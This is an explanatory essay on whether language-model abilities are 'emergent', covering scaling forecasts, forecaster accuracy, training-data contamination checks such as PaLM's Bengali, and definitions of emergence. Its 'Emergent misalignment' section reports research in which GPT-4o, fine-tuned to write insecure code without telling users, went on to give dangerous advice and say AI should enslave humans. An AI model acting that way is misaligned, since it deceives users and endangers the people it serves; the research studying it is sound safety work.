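| Test | Forecast | Result | Error relative to the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval, first series | 5.987% | 5.990% | 0.05% |
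| HumanEval, second series | 4.402% | 4.279% | 2.9% |
| Date Understanding | 0.352% | 0.346% | 1.7% |
| Emoji Movie | 0.311% | 0.261% | 19% |

Only the smallest of these errors appears in the abstract. A simpler method, which fits one curve to the whole test, did worse on the first three rows but better on Emoji Movie, where its prediction was 9 per cent too low. A forecaster therefore has to commit to one method beforehand, because otherwise they could choose whichever turned out to be more accurate. The extrapolation was also short, since the target model had 1.6 times as many parameters as the largest model in the fit and about 2.6 times the training compute.

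Hu and colleagues then tried eight BIG-bench tasks that test in-context learning with unusual patterns. On five of them, performance improved faster and faster compared with the formula. A need for several reasoning steps could not explain this, because the hardest step would make progress slower than the formula predicts. The researchers got a better fit by assuming that the network has two ways of reaching an answer and that the one that improves faster with size takes over. But they chose this new formula after seeing the curves, and they say they have only fitted performance on these tasks, not yet predicted it.

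PASSUNTIL does not suit multiple-choice tests, where a guess often succeeds. Scores on such tests are also hard to forecast from the probability of the right answer. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024) attributes this to the probability that models give to wrong options. Suppose a model gives the right option a probability of 30 per cent. It answers correctly if the other three have 25, 25 and 20 per cent, but wrongly if one of them has 40 per cent. A forecaster therefore also has to predict how the probabilities of the wrong options will change.

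### Bringing the threshold forward

PASSUNTIL needs a model that succeeds occasionally. Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, studied how to predict an ability when every available model scores at chance. Their method relies on *fine-tuning*, which is further training on a particular task. Fine-tuning lets weaker models do the task, and with more examples, even weaker models can do it.

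They describe accuracy as flat until the pre-training loss falls to a threshold *E*, and as rising in a straight line after that. They fine-tune small models on different numbers of examples, *D*, and fit

E(D) = k(log D)^α + C

to see how the threshold moves. They then extend this curve back to the handful of examples in an ordinary few-shot prompt. The result is a forecast of the loss at which models will leave chance without fine-tuning.

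The test used saved copies of the 3-billion-parameter OpenLLaMA model to forecast the loss at which the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions would start to score above chance. A forecast counted as successful if it was within 0.1 of the actual loss, and the forecasts for all four benchmarks were. The later copies were then withheld to see how early the method would have worked.

| Benchmark | Furthest successful forecast, in training compute |
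|---|---|
| MMLU | 4.3 times ahead |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 3.9 times ahead |
| CoLA (judging whether sentences are grammatical) | 2.3 times ahead |
| CommonsenseQA (everyday reasoning) | 1.9 times ahead |

An error of 0.1 in loss can correspond to a large error in model size. On the illustrative curve in the previous section, a model reaches a loss of 2.3 at about 5.5 billion parameters, 2.2 at 10 billion and 2.1 at about 21 billion.

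Snell and colleagues also knew beforehand that models eventually score above chance on all four benchmarks, so their test could not show how often the method would predict a threshold for a task on which models never do. They made one forecast without knowing the answer, for APPS, a set of hard programming problems that Meta's LLaMA 2 models almost always failed. They predicted a threshold of about 325 billion parameters (range 250 to 500 billion). The largest LLaMA 2 model has 70 billion, so they could not check the forecast.

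### Forecasts from 2025 and 2026

In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found that only 18 of them, or 39 per cent, improved smoothly and predictably as the loss fell. On the other 28, scores got worse, rose and then fell, varied noisily, showed no trend or jumped suddenly. Most of these patterns involve no sudden jump, so an ability can be hard to extrapolate even if it didn't appear suddenly. The pattern also depended on the set-up. For example, scores on CommonsenseQA rose and fell in one group's models but followed a smooth curve in another's.

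At Apple, Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, got much better results. They trained 130 models with up to 17 billion parameters and fitted

−log Q = A / C^α,

where *Q* is accuracy, adjusted for guessing on multiple-choice tests, and *C* is training compute. They forecast the scores of models with up to 6.7 times more compute on twelve benchmarks. The average error was 2 percentage points, ranging from 0.5 on a science test to 5.6 on GSM8K. Forecasting accuracy directly from compute worked better than forecasting a smooth metric first and converting it to accuracy, because the second method adds up the errors of both steps.

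Part of the difference comes from which runs were used in the fits. Krajewski and colleagues trained all the models themselves, consistently, and left out runs that scored less than 5 points above chance because their scores were too noisy. Their success therefore concerns abilities that have already begun to appear. Poor training of small models may explain some of the failures elsewhere. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) tried to forecast the loss of a model with 268 million parameters from models with 4 to 34 million. They got an accurate law when they tried 256 combinations of training settings at each size, but could see no reliable law with 4 or 16. They still caution that extrapolation magnifies small errors, and that a forecast of the loss is often not enough to tell what the model will be able to do.

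A smooth metric can help with prediction if it is close enough to the task. In *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026) gave models solutions written by experts and recorded, at each token, measures such as whether the expert's choice was among the model's top guesses. A model that cannot solve a problem may still rank the right next step highly when given the steps before it. Patel and colleagues used these measurements from early in training to forecast accuracy across an 18-fold increase in compute, with about half the error of forecasts based on ordinary loss or on compute. Wei had not seen this sort of evidence in 2023.

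Other forecasts predict when an ability will appear during a single training run. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) reports that the same ability appeared at different times in models that differed only in their random seed. A forecast for one run should therefore give a range of times.

Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, gave such ranges for *induction*, the ability to continue a sequence by copying what followed the same token earlier. In small transformers, an attention head that looks at the previous token forms before induction appears. Howe measured this head in 30 runs and arrived at the rule that induction will appear 825 to 1,125 steps after the head reaches a certain strength. The rule gave a warning about 15 per cent of the training run in advance, whereas a warning based on the loss came only about 50 steps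 ahead. Howe registered the rule publicly before training new models. Induction appeared within the forecast range in ten out of ten runs with a wider network, and in nine out of ten with a different artificial language.

Howe also checked the rule for false alarms by training models that could not develop induction. The rule raised none at first, but it raised a false alarm in all ten runs with a language where looking at the previous token was useful for another reason. A version that also required early signs of copying raised none. Halving the learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes the parameters, more than doubled the delay, so Howe replaced the fixed number of steps with a proportion of the time since training began. The work is a good example of how to test a forecast, but it covers tiny networks and one ability, and researchers already knew that ability's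 forerunner.

Any method of predicting abilities can fail when developers change how they train models. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) tests a method that compares models' answers on benchmarks they have largely mastered to predict the abilities of models released about six months later. The method underestimated the mathematical ability of the reasoning models of early 2025, whose scores had risen sharply.

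The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) concludes that researchers disagree about how unpredictable such leaps are and cannot yet tell whether new methods will make them easier to forecast. Its example is the addition of large numbers, where scores jumped once people prompted models to work step by step. A forecast of scores for direct answers would not have applied to step-by-step prompting, so a forecast needs to specify the prompt.

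### What people expected

To find out whether an ability surprised people, someone has to ask them beforehand what they expect. In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt's research group did this through Hypermind, a platform that pays forecasters for accuracy. Forecasters predicted the best score any system would have on four benchmarks on 30 June of each of the next four years, with a $5,000 prize pool for each benchmark. Steinhardt's *AI forecasting one year in* (2022) gives the first results.

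| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU | 57.1% | about 68% |

Both results were far out in the tails of the forecasters' distributions. Progress was also somewhat faster than they expected in recognising actions in videos, but slower in recognising images altered to fool the model.

The MATH result appeared on the day the question closed. If the question had closed a day earlier, the best score would have been about 7 per cent, and the forecasters would have been slightly too optimistic. The website also limited how wide some forecasts could be. But Steinhardt had separately paid Samotsvety, a forecasting group with a good record, to forecast the 2026 MATH score without that limit. The score reached in June 2022 was already at about the 75th percentile of their 2026 forecast.

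Steinhardt suspected that most machine-learning researchers would have done even worse. His only evidence was his own earlier remarks and conversations, such as one in which somebody called MATH pointless because it was far too hard for existing models. He had no registered forecasts from these researchers.

Steinhardt registered his own forecasts for the second year. His *AI forecasting two years in* (2023) reports that the MATH result fell at the 41st percentile of his distribution and the MMLU result at the 66th, so neither should have surprised him. The crowd on the forecasting site Metaculus did about as well, but Hypermind's forecasters again missed MMLU by a wide margin. A separate tournament had asked only about later years, so Steinhardt had to judge its forecasts against newer ones. By that measure, AI experts seemed to do better than generalists with strong forecasting records.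 He thought the experts looked better than in his first report partly because they had now given numbers, with some incentive to be right, instead of informal opinions.

One participant said they had skipped the MMLU question because they had known GPT-4's result for many months before the public did. Some people already knew the score that surprised Hypermind's forecasters, so anyone who calls a result surprising has to say whom it surprised.

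Later forecasts have varied in accuracy. According to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, the median forecast in a survey was 40 per cent for FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, and the result was 40.7. On Cybench, which tests cybersecurity skills, the median was 20 points too low. On OSWorld, which tests simple computer tasks, the median was 60 per cent. Epoch AI first recorded the OSWorld result as 66.3 per cent, then corrected it to 72.6, which doubled the forecast's error.

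All of these questions were about dates, so a missed forecast does not show that scores rise unpredictably with scale.

### Emergent misalignment

The name "emergent misalignment" shows how easily people confuse surprise with the other meanings of "emergence". In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on examples of an assistant writing code with security flaws and not telling the user about them. The model then sometimes gave dangerous advice or said that AI should enslave humans, in response to questions that had nothing to do with code.

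"Emergent" fits this result best in the sense that no training was aimed at the behaviour. The researchers trained the model to write insecure code, and it became hostile towards people. They could show this by comparing the fine-tuned model with the original, without a series of models of different sizes. The name therefore does not imply that the behaviour appears suddenly or only at scale.

The researchers also called the result surprising. According to Owain Evans, who led the team, before publication they showed other researchers a long list of possible results, with the real ones mixed in, and asked how surprising each would be. The respondents found the real results highly surprising. This survey is much better evidence than the team's own recollection, but it is weaker than a forecasting contest because the respondents did not give probabilities that anyone could score.

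Surprise depends on who is asked and when. Anyone who repeats the experiment after reading the paper will expect the misbehaviour, even though the model behaves just as it did before. If "emergent" meant only "unexpected", the name would have stopped being accurate soon after publication. The survey also has to be run before respondents learn the result, because people who already know a result tend to overestimate how well they would have predicted it.

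Researchers disagree about whether the misalignment appears abruptly during fine-tuning. Turner, Soligo and colleagues reported in *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (2025) that it does. They fine-tuned a small set of added parameters, leaving the rest of the model unchanged, and found that these parameters changed direction within a short stretch of training, along with a sharp change in behaviour. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) also produced misalignment by narrow fine-tuning, but found no abrupt transition that reliably marked its start. The added parameters sometimes shifted abruptly, but often not when behaviour changed. The parameters also drifted back and forth whether the model was becoming more or less aligned.

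The same experiments also produced a misleadingly sudden recovery, in which a few examples of good behaviour seemed to realign the model almost at once. When the researchers evened out superficial differences between the two sets of training text while keeping the meaning, the sudden recovery disappeared, and they could make the model misaligned and aligned again repeatedly.

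## Checking whether the model was trained for the ability

The claim that nobody trained a model for an ability can mean four things. The table below applies each meaning to a model that translates Bengali into English.

| Version of the claim | What it says about Bengali | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| No training objective named the task | Training rewarded correct next tokens, not correct translations | A training stage that scored translations |
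| No fine-tuning data targeted the task | No later training used translation exercises | Translation exercises in the fine-tuning data |
| The developers did not know of relevant data | Nobody at the company knew that the text included translations | A record showing that they knew |
| Nothing in the data could have taught the task | The text held nothing from which a model could learn to translate Bengali | Translated passages, or other text that would do |

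The first version is true of almost everything a pre-trained language model does, because the model's only objective is to predict the next token. It applies equally to spelling and translation, so we learn little about either from it. The second version rules out more, but only people with access to the fine-tuning data can check it. The third is about what people knew, so it needs the same kind of evidence as a claim of surprise. The fourth is the strong form of "not trained for" and the hardest to establish.

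### The model that picked up Bengali

The CBS programme *60 Minutes* broadcast an item about Google's AI on 16 April 2023, according to Quartz. The correspondent said that one of Google's programs had "adapted on its own" to questions in Bengali, a language he claimed it was not trained to know. Google's James Manyika added that after a little prompting it could translate "all of Bengali".

BuzzFeed News identified the program as PaLM and reported a reply from Margaret Mitchell, who had co-led Google's AI ethics team. Mitchell cited Google's paper, which reported that Bengali made up 0.026 per cent of PaLM's training data. Google trained PaLM on 780 billion tokens, so if that share refers to tokens, about 200 million were in Bengali. A Google spokesperson answered that the company had never denied training PaLM on Bengali, and that it had trained the model to complete sentences in many languages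 but not to translate or answer questions. The spokesperson's answer is the first version of the claim, and it does not support what CBS told its viewers.

In a keynote speech, Google's chief executive said that PaLM "has never seen parallel sentences between Bengali and English" (Pichai, 2022). Briakou, Cherry and Foster (2023), in *Searching for Needles in a Haystack*, searched PaLM's training data and found 43,046 such pairs. Their search makes some mistakes, but even if nine in ten of the pairs were wrong, more than 4,000 would remain. The prompt in Pichai's demonstration also included translations, in the form of two Bengali questions with answers in both languages.

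The search therefore refutes the claim that nothing in the data could have taught PaLM to translate Bengali, but not Google's narrower claim about the training objective. If Google's staff believed the keynote in 2022, the claim about what the developers didn't know was also true until Briakou and colleagues searched the data.

### What each check can show

Finding 43,046 sentence pairs shows that PaLM could have learned from them, but not that it did. The table below lists five checks, roughly in order of effort.

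| Check | Positive result | Negative result |
|---|---|---|
| Search the training data for copies of the test items | The model could have memorised those answers | The model did not memorise exact copies from the text searched |
| Search for near relatives of the test items | The model could have learned the ability from them | The text holds none of the kind the search can detect |
| Alter the test items | A lower score: the model relied on familiar items, or the new ones are harder | An equal score: the ability extends to the altered items, wherever it came from |
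| Remove the relevant data and retrain | A lower score: the data contributed to the ability | An equal score: other data were enough, or the removal was incomplete |
| Compare base and instruction-tuned models | Only the tuned model succeeds: tuning taught the ability, or made the model use it on request | Both succeed: pre-training was enough |

Several of these results can refute the strong form, but none can prove it, because a search can miss relevant text and a model can learn one thing from text about something else.

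### Searching for copies and near relatives

The simplest method is to search the training data for long runs of words that also appear in the test. *Evaluating from Benign to Dynamic Adversarial* (2025) notes that OpenAI used this method for GPT-2 and GPT-3. Brown and colleagues also searched GPT-3's training data for their 2,000 three-digit addition problems and found only 17. GPT-3 got about 80 per cent of the problems right, so memorised copies can account for less than one percentage point of its score. GPT-3 may still have learned to add from other sums in its training data, since the web contains many.

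A search for exact copies also misses paraphrases, translations, and blog posts or teaching materials that work through a test question. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) counts all of these as contamination. Near-copies are common even in small datasets. Rogers and Luccioni cite a finding that about 30 per cent of the test questions in three popular question-answering benchmarks had a near-duplicate in the benchmark's own training set. They add that a company's training data may include text that was never public, such as test questions that researchers typed into an earlier model.

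Briakou and colleagues show how to search training text for examples of a task instead of copies of test questions. They looked for translations in PaLM's training text, which they split into stretches of up to 2,048 tokens. A program labelled the language of each token. Where a stretch contained both English and another language, a second program turned each sentence into a list of numbers representing its meaning. Two sentences in different languages counted as a translation if their numbers were similar enough, whatever their wording. The search found more than 30 million sentence pairs across 44 languages, in 0.34 per cent of the stretches.

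The researchers also read 100 of the stretches labelled as English and French. Twenty contained translations, and another 20 contained text with related meanings. Fifty-five contained both languages for reasons other than translation, such as unrelated texts sharing a web page, and the other five were errors. The true amount of relevant text is probably larger, because the search covered only whole sentences paired with English and would have missed a Bengali word list or a translation from Bengali into Hindi.

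When a company keeps its training data secret, outsiders can check what a model was trained on only by testing it. *LingGym* (2025) is a multiple-choice test about little-studied languages that normally supplies helpful grammatical information with each question. When the researchers gave only the sentence, every model still scored above the 25 per cent expected from guessing. They concluded that the training data probably included some of the languages, since the grammar books used to make the test are freely available online.

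Comparing well-documented subjects with little-documented ones can strengthen such evidence. *GameBoyWorlds* (2026) asked models 100 factual questions about each of four Pokémon games. Two were official releases, and two were fan-made versions that look and play much the same but that few people have written about. GPT-5.6 Sol answered all 200 questions about the official games and 58 of the 200 about the fan-made ones. The gap suggests that many of its answers came from text about the particular game rather than general knowledge of how such games work.

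A model may know something and not use it. *FlashAdventure* (2025) tested whether models already knew the adventure games they were about to play. GPT-4o showed signs of contamination on three of ten questions, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet on none. Yet Claude played better, and in one case GPT-4o described what to do and then failed to do it. Evidence that a model has seen the answers is therefore not enough to explain its score.

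### Altering the test

A model that has memorised a test should do worse on new questions of the same kind. Researchers wrote GSM1k, a new set of questions in the style of the school mathematics test GSM8K, and some models did up to 8 per cent worse on it, according to *EsoLang-Bench* (2026). Another group changed only the order of the answers in MMLU, and accuracy fell by up to 13 per cent. These drops show that familiar questions inflated the scores, but they are far too small for memorised answers to explain the whole score, because a model that had only memorised GSM8K would have failed nearly all of GSM1k.

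Newly written questions may not be new to the model. Rogers and Luccioni describe a Microsoft team that wrote its own questions for GPT-4 and checked them against public web data. The team concluded that GPT-4 had a very advanced theory of mind, the ability to work out what other people think, but at least two later studies reached the opposite conclusion.

A more demanding alteration changes the rules of the task. *Neither Stochastic Parroting nor AGI* (Bonial, Torgbi and Tayyar Madabushi, 2025) describes an experiment in which models did arithmetic in base 9, where 5 + 6 is written as 12. The models did better than chance but much worse than on ordinary arithmetic. Bonial and colleagues take this as a sign that models extrapolate from what was common in their training data. But people would also find base 9 harder, so difficulty may explain part of the drop. Comparing the models with people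 on both tests would help to separate the two explanations.

Chess is a good case for this check. The web contains many records of chess games, which explains how ChatGPT could produce plausible moves. But this doesn't show whether a model can choose a good move in a position that no record contains. *Confident at the moment of action* (2026) describes Game Arena, a series of contests between language models that is meant to test this. Its organisers noticed that models kept playing a few memorised openings, above all the Sicilian Defence, so in one version each game begins from one of the twenty most popular pairs of first moves.

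This keeps the models from playing only their usual openings, but the most popular openings also have the most recorded games, so a model could keep recalling moves from those games for some time. Starting from a position reached by random legal moves would be a stricter test. Good play from there would show that the model can do more than repeat recorded games, though it might still have learned that ability by training on them.

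### Removing the data and retraining

Researchers can test whether a model gained an ability from certain text by training it again without that text. Retraining PaLM itself, which has 540 billion parameters, was impractical, so Briakou and colleagues trained smaller versions with 1 billion and 8 billion. They replaced one kind of text at a time with other text, so that every model trained on the same amount. The table below shows how well the models translated French, German, Spanish and Italian into English without examples in the prompt. The scores are in BLEU, which measures overlap with a human translation.

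| Training text | 1 billion parameters | 8 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 12.5 | 24.0 |
| Without translations | 5.1 | 22.2 |
| Without any text that mixes English with another language | 3.9 | 22.4 |
| English only | 1.1 | 17.3 |

Translations made up only 0.5 per cent of the training examples, but removing them cut the smaller model's score by more than half. The larger model's score fell by less than 2 points. Briakou and colleagues suggest that larger models make better use of weak or rare clues.

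Some French remained in the training text because the program that sorted the text by language made mistakes. The score of 17.3 therefore doesn't show that the model learned to translate French from English text alone, which would be an example of the strong form. The model could translate only from languages written in the Latin alphabet, which suggests that it was using their similarities to English. If the researchers had not checked what the program missed, they could easily have reported that the ability came from nowhere.

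The experiment provides little evidence about Bengali because the 8-billion-parameter model could hardly translate the group of languages that includes it. The model scored only 2.6 on that group with all the data and 2.0 without translations. Nobody has retrained a model of PaLM's size without the Bengali translations in its training data.

Searching and retraining partly answer Rogers and Luccioni's complaint that no method existed for connecting an output with all the text that made it possible. Open training data also help, because outsiders can search them. But in her September 2025 slides, Rogers still saw no method that went beyond obvious memorisation, even for open models. *LLMs are not stochastic parrots* (2026) tested models on invented language rules and chose OLMo partly because anyone can inspect its training data. The researchers left that inspection to future work and said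 that proving the rules absent would be a substantial research project in itself. Researchers can now find text that may have taught an ability and use a small model to test whether it did, but they still cannot confirm that a large body of text contains nothing relevant.

### Comparing base and instruction-tuned models

A *base model* has been through pre-training only. If an ability appears in an instruction-tuned model but not in its base model, the instruction tuning may have taught it. In 2023, Lu and colleagues used this comparison to test abilities that others had called emergent. They ran more than 1,000 experiments on 22 tasks, with 18 models from the GPT-3, T5, LLaMA and Falcon families.

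Without instruction tuning or examples in the prompt, the models did little better than guessing on 20 of the tasks. Berti and colleagues identify the two exceptions as Hindu Knowledge, which tests facts a model can recall from its training, and Nonsense Word Grammar, which tests whether a model can handle the grammar of made-up words. Neither task requires much reasoning. Lu and colleagues concluded that most of the supposed abilities were in-context learning, and that instruction tuning lets a model use in-context learning without examples.

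Their results fit that explanation, but a low score from a base model is hard to interpret. A base model continues text, so it may follow a question with another question. Examples in the prompt show it what kind of answer to give, as well as how to solve the problem. A model that fails without examples may therefore lack the skill, or it may have the skill but continue the text instead of answering.

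A follow-up, *The Inherent Limits of Pretrained LLMs* (2025), compares instruction-tuned models with base models that had examples in their prompts. It reports that their abilities converge, and concludes that larger models are better at drawing on their training data. We would expect the abilities to converge if instruction tuning and examples give access to the same ones. But two models may also succeed on the same tasks for different reasons, because some tasks are harder than others for any model.

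Berti and colleagues object that the models Lu and colleagues tested are out of date. Claude 3.5 Sonnet got 96.4 per cent on GSM8K, OpenAI's o3 got 87.7 per cent on a test of PhD-level science, and models have improved a great deal since. The 2023 results no longer describe what language models can do, but Lu and colleagues may still be right about where the abilities of those early models came from. High scores from later models cannot settle that, because developers trained models such as o3 further by reinforcement learning, which rewards successful solutions. If that training included mathematics problems, the developers did train the model to solve them.

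The same comparison can show that a behaviour came from pre-training. *In Search of Machine Normativity* (Anagnou and Salge, 2026) discusses an experiment in which researchers took questions a model could answer correctly and asked them again after listing imaginary participants who had all given the same wrong answer. Models often switched to the majority's answer. Instruction tuning sharply reduced this behaviour in the Gemma 2 and Llama 3 models, so the tuning cannot have been its source. Anagnou and Salge think the models learned it from text written by people, who also tend to conform.

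### Whether anyone trained models to learn in context

If Lu and colleagues are right, most of the abilities they tested depend on in-context learning, so we need to ask where in-context learning came from. GPT-3's training had no explicit objective for it, but *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers* (Chan et al., 2022) traces it to the training data. Rogers and Luccioni summarize the results as suggesting that in-context learning appears only in transformers trained on sequences with a similar structure to those used to test for it.

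Ordinary text contains many such sequences. A glossary lists words with their meanings, one after another, and a page of exercises repeats the same kind of question with answers. A model that uses the earlier entries to predict the next one will have a lower loss, so next-token training rewards in-context learning even though nobody intended it to. In the Basque experiment by Elhady and colleagues, a 7-billion-parameter model lost most of this ability when they changed its training text, which supports this explanation.

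In-context learning was "not trained for" in the sense that no training objective specified it. The stronger claim, that nothing in training led to the ability, is false if Chan and colleagues are right that it came from the structure of the data.

### Social conventions among language models

The dispute over the naming game is about whether models created something new or repeated what they had read. *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024) used populations of 24 agents, all running the same language model. A program repeatedly paired two agents at random, and each chose a letter from a list of ten. Both agents gained 100 points if their letters matched and lost 50 if they didn't. Each agent's prompt included an instruction to maximise the agent's own points and a record of the last five rounds it had played, but did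 not mention a population.

With each of the four models tested, the whole population came to use a single letter. The winning letter varied between runs, but some letters won more often than others. In two of the models, this bias appeared even though individual agents had shown no significant preference at the start.

Barrie and Tornberg object that the program pushed agents towards agreement by cutting each agent's list down to the matching name after a match. Their main objection is that the models recognised the game. They showed the prompt to 14 models, ten times each, and asked what it resembled. Most identified a coordination game and described repeating the choice after a match as the best move. Many also predicted that the players would settle on one choice. The agents may therefore have been following descriptions of such games in their training data. Barrie and Tornberg think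 that disguising the game would not help, and that researchers would need to invent a new one or control the training data.

The original team responded in Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"*. They asked several models whether they were playing against one person or a whole population, and every model always answered one person. An agent that believes this and sticks to its first successful name would hinder wider agreement, because different pairs start with different names.

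Some arithmetic supports them. In the version with two names, agents nearly always repeated a name after a first-round match (99.4 per cent in one set of results) and changed it after a mismatch (97.3 per cent). If they always did so, an agent using A and an agent using B would swap names when they met, and a population that started with 14 agents using A and 10 using B would keep that split for ever. The simple rule that the models can recite therefore does not produce agreement, so the way agents used their longer memories must have mattered.

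The reply also cites experiments in which a few agents always used a different name. Once there were enough of them, the rest of the population abandoned the established name. Some Llama 3.1 populations switched names without any such group. Agents that were following a script about stable conventions should have kept the name they had.

The best argument for the original team is that each agent knew only its own last five rounds, so it could not deliberately act out a result about a population, even if it had read the study that reported it. Barrie and Tornberg's objection is much stronger against claims about single agents, since a model could easily have learned from text to repeat what worked. However, as Flint Ashery and colleagues say, the fact that a model recognises a game does not prove that it uses what it knows about the game.

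The two sides also mean different things by "emergence". The original team calls a convention emergent if local interactions lead to agreement across a population without any central authority, regardless of what was in the models' training data.

Anagnou and Salge accept that the result is a convention, but point out that the experimenters rewarded the models for matching, and that such rewards are known to produce conventions. The study shows that models can form a convention when rewarded for agreeing, but not what they would do without that reward.

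A follow-up by Flint and colleagues (2026) used two names and simulated much larger populations. Above a certain size, every population that reached agreement chose the same name. That size ranged from two agents to about ten thousand, depending on the model and the pair of names. The agents' slight preferences from training grew stronger as the agents interacted. Training can therefore determine which convention a population adopts, even if no text in the training data specifies it.

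### Skills that follow from other skills

A skill can be missing from the training data and still follow from skills that are there. For example, a model trained on translations between Bengali and English and between English and French could combine the two to translate Bengali into French, even if the data contain no translations between Bengali and French. This is ordinary generalisation, which is the purpose of training, since a model that could handle only its training examples would be of little use.

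Bonial and colleagues give several examples in which the test item cannot have been in the training data. In one, researchers made up the phrase "winking at pringles" and told models that it meant indulging in frivolity. After a single example, the models could interpret the phrase in new sentences. In another, a base version of Llama 3 was given "1 + 3 = 5; 7 + 12 = 20; 8 + 3 =" and answered 12, following the pattern of adding one to each sum. The models cannot have memorised these answers, but they may still have learned how to do the tasks from the training text, which is full of sums and of definitions followed by uses.

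Such a result is more impressive the further the new skill lies from anything in the training data. Rogers asks whether people would call translation from French emergent if the training data contained no word lists, no translated word lists, no parallel texts, or no French at all. Each condition leaves the model less to learn from and makes the claim of emergence bolder. PaLM's Bengali does not meet the third condition, because the model's training data included parallel texts. Mitchell considers the last condition impossible to meet, because no system can produce well-formed sentences in a language it has never had access to.

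Taken literally, the strong form may be almost impossible for any ability to meet. A network begins with random parameters, so whatever it can do after training must come from its data, its design, the training procedure or chance. People who say that nothing in the data taught a model an ability usually mean that the data contained nothing closely resembling the task. That weaker claim can be tested once they say how close a resemblance would count against it.

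## Looking for a change in how the network works inside

A network that has memorised every three-digit sum and one that adds column by column get identical scores on those sums, and their scores may have risen along the same curve. A researcher would have to look inside the networks or test them on longer sums to tell them apart.

In *Large Language Models and Emergence*, Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell argue that benchmark curves cannot show whether an ability is emergent. They would call an ability emergent only if the network succeeds at the task and also has a new *coarse-grained* description. Such a description leaves out most of the detail and keeps a few quantities that are enough to predict what the network will do.

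### Coarse-graining

Their main example is a fluid. A millilitre of water contains about 3 × 10²² molecules. Following each molecule's position and momentum takes six numbers, or about 2 × 10²³ in all. Engineers instead treat water as a continuous substance and work with bulk quantities such as mass and pressure. These quantities *screen off* the molecules, which means that anyone who knows them gains nothing by learning about individual molecules as well. If *F* is the future flow, *M* the bulk quantities and *m* the state of every molecule, then

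P(F | M, m) = P(F | M).

In practice this holds only approximately, and the approximation improves gradually as the number of molecules grows. In a thin gas, the number of molecules in a small region typically varies from its average, *N*, by a fraction of about 1/√*N*, which is 10 per cent for 100 molecules and 0.1 per cent for a million. Molecules do not become a fluid at any particular number, and Krakauer and colleagues do not require an abrupt change for emergence.

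They list five conditions, and say that the word typically applies when at least some of them hold.

| Condition | What it requires | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Scaling | Adding more parts produces an organisation that a shorter description fits | Molecules forming a fluid |
| Criticality | A rapid change produces an organisation that a new description fits | A metal becoming magnetic as it cools |
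| Compression | The system itself uses a compressed representation to work better | Sensory perception |
| New bases | The system finds a small "alphabet" from which it can build many patterns | Cells in the visual system that respond to simple patterns of light |
| Generalisation | What the system acquired for one task helps it with different ones | Maps of space in the brain that also handle other kinds of information |

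A steep curve alone meets none of the first four criteria. Even criticality requires new organisation as well as a rapid change. Testers could check generalisation without looking inside a network, but Krakauer and colleagues treat a coarse-grained description as the minimum for any claim of emergence.

### Weak and strong emergence

According to the encyclopedia entry *Emergent Properties*, philosophers usually say an emergent thing depends on its parts but is also in some way autonomous. They disagree about how much autonomy it has. In *Varieties of Emergence*, the philosopher David Chalmers calls a phenomenon *strongly emergent* if nobody could deduce the truths about it from truths about the lower level, even in principle. It is *weakly emergent* if those truths are merely unexpected, given the principles that govern the lower level.

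No ability of a language model is strongly emergent in this sense. Anyone with the model's parameters, the prompt and the random numbers used to choose tokens could calculate its answer by arithmetic. CSET also says that definitions of strong emergence do not apply to deep learning. *What is emergence, after all?* (2025) rejects strong emergence for science in general, because it would add causes with no basis in the behaviour of the parts.

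Chalmers's weak kind of emergence depends on what people expect, but Mark Bedau's 1997 definition, quoted in *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?*, does not. Bedau calls a system's large-scale behaviour weakly emergent if the only way to derive it from the parts is to simulate the system.

Krakauer and colleagues come close to requiring the opposite of what Bedau does, because a coarse-grained description lets us predict behaviour without simulating every part. If we could predict a system only by running it in full detail, it would be emergent by Bedau's definition but not by theirs.

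### Order from simple parts and order from complex data

Quartz produces a voltage when squeezed. This property comes from many simple parts that follow simple rules. Krakauer and colleagues call this "knowledge-out" emergence. In "knowledge-in" emergence, a system such as a brain or a language model takes in structured information from a complicated environment.

Claims of emergence in knowledge-in systems need more evidence, because training adjusts each parameter individually and may have put the behaviour in piece by piece. Krakauer and colleagues therefore want to see both the local mechanism and the global pattern it produces. In a simulated flock, for example, each bird keeps its distance from its neighbours, matches their direction and stays close to the group. These rules are enough for the flock to steer around obstacles together.

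A system built piece by piece can also improve suddenly. Krakauer and colleagues give the example of a computer program that fails until the programmer adds the last control loop. The jump in performance is real, but they would not call it emergent.

They add that the case for emergence weakens as text contains more information about the world. In the extreme case, a network might have an internal feature for every detail in its data, and no shorter description would exist.

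They also set a higher standard for emergent *intelligence*, which means solving many problems with a few adaptable ideas. Kilov (2026), in *Emergence is Overrated*, objects that most human expertise would not meet that standard, but his objection does not apply to their test for abilities.

### Why double descent is not evidence

As networks grow, their loss on new examples sometimes falls, rises and then falls again. This is called *double descent*. Some researchers have proposed it as an example of emergence because the usual relationship between size and loss no longer holds.

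The same thing can happen when someone fits a polynomial to 20 noisy points. With five coefficients, the polynomial follows the general trend. With 20, only one polynomial passes through every point, and it may swing wildly between them and so predict new points badly. With 200, infinitely many polynomials pass through every point, and a method that picks one with small coefficients may predict well again.

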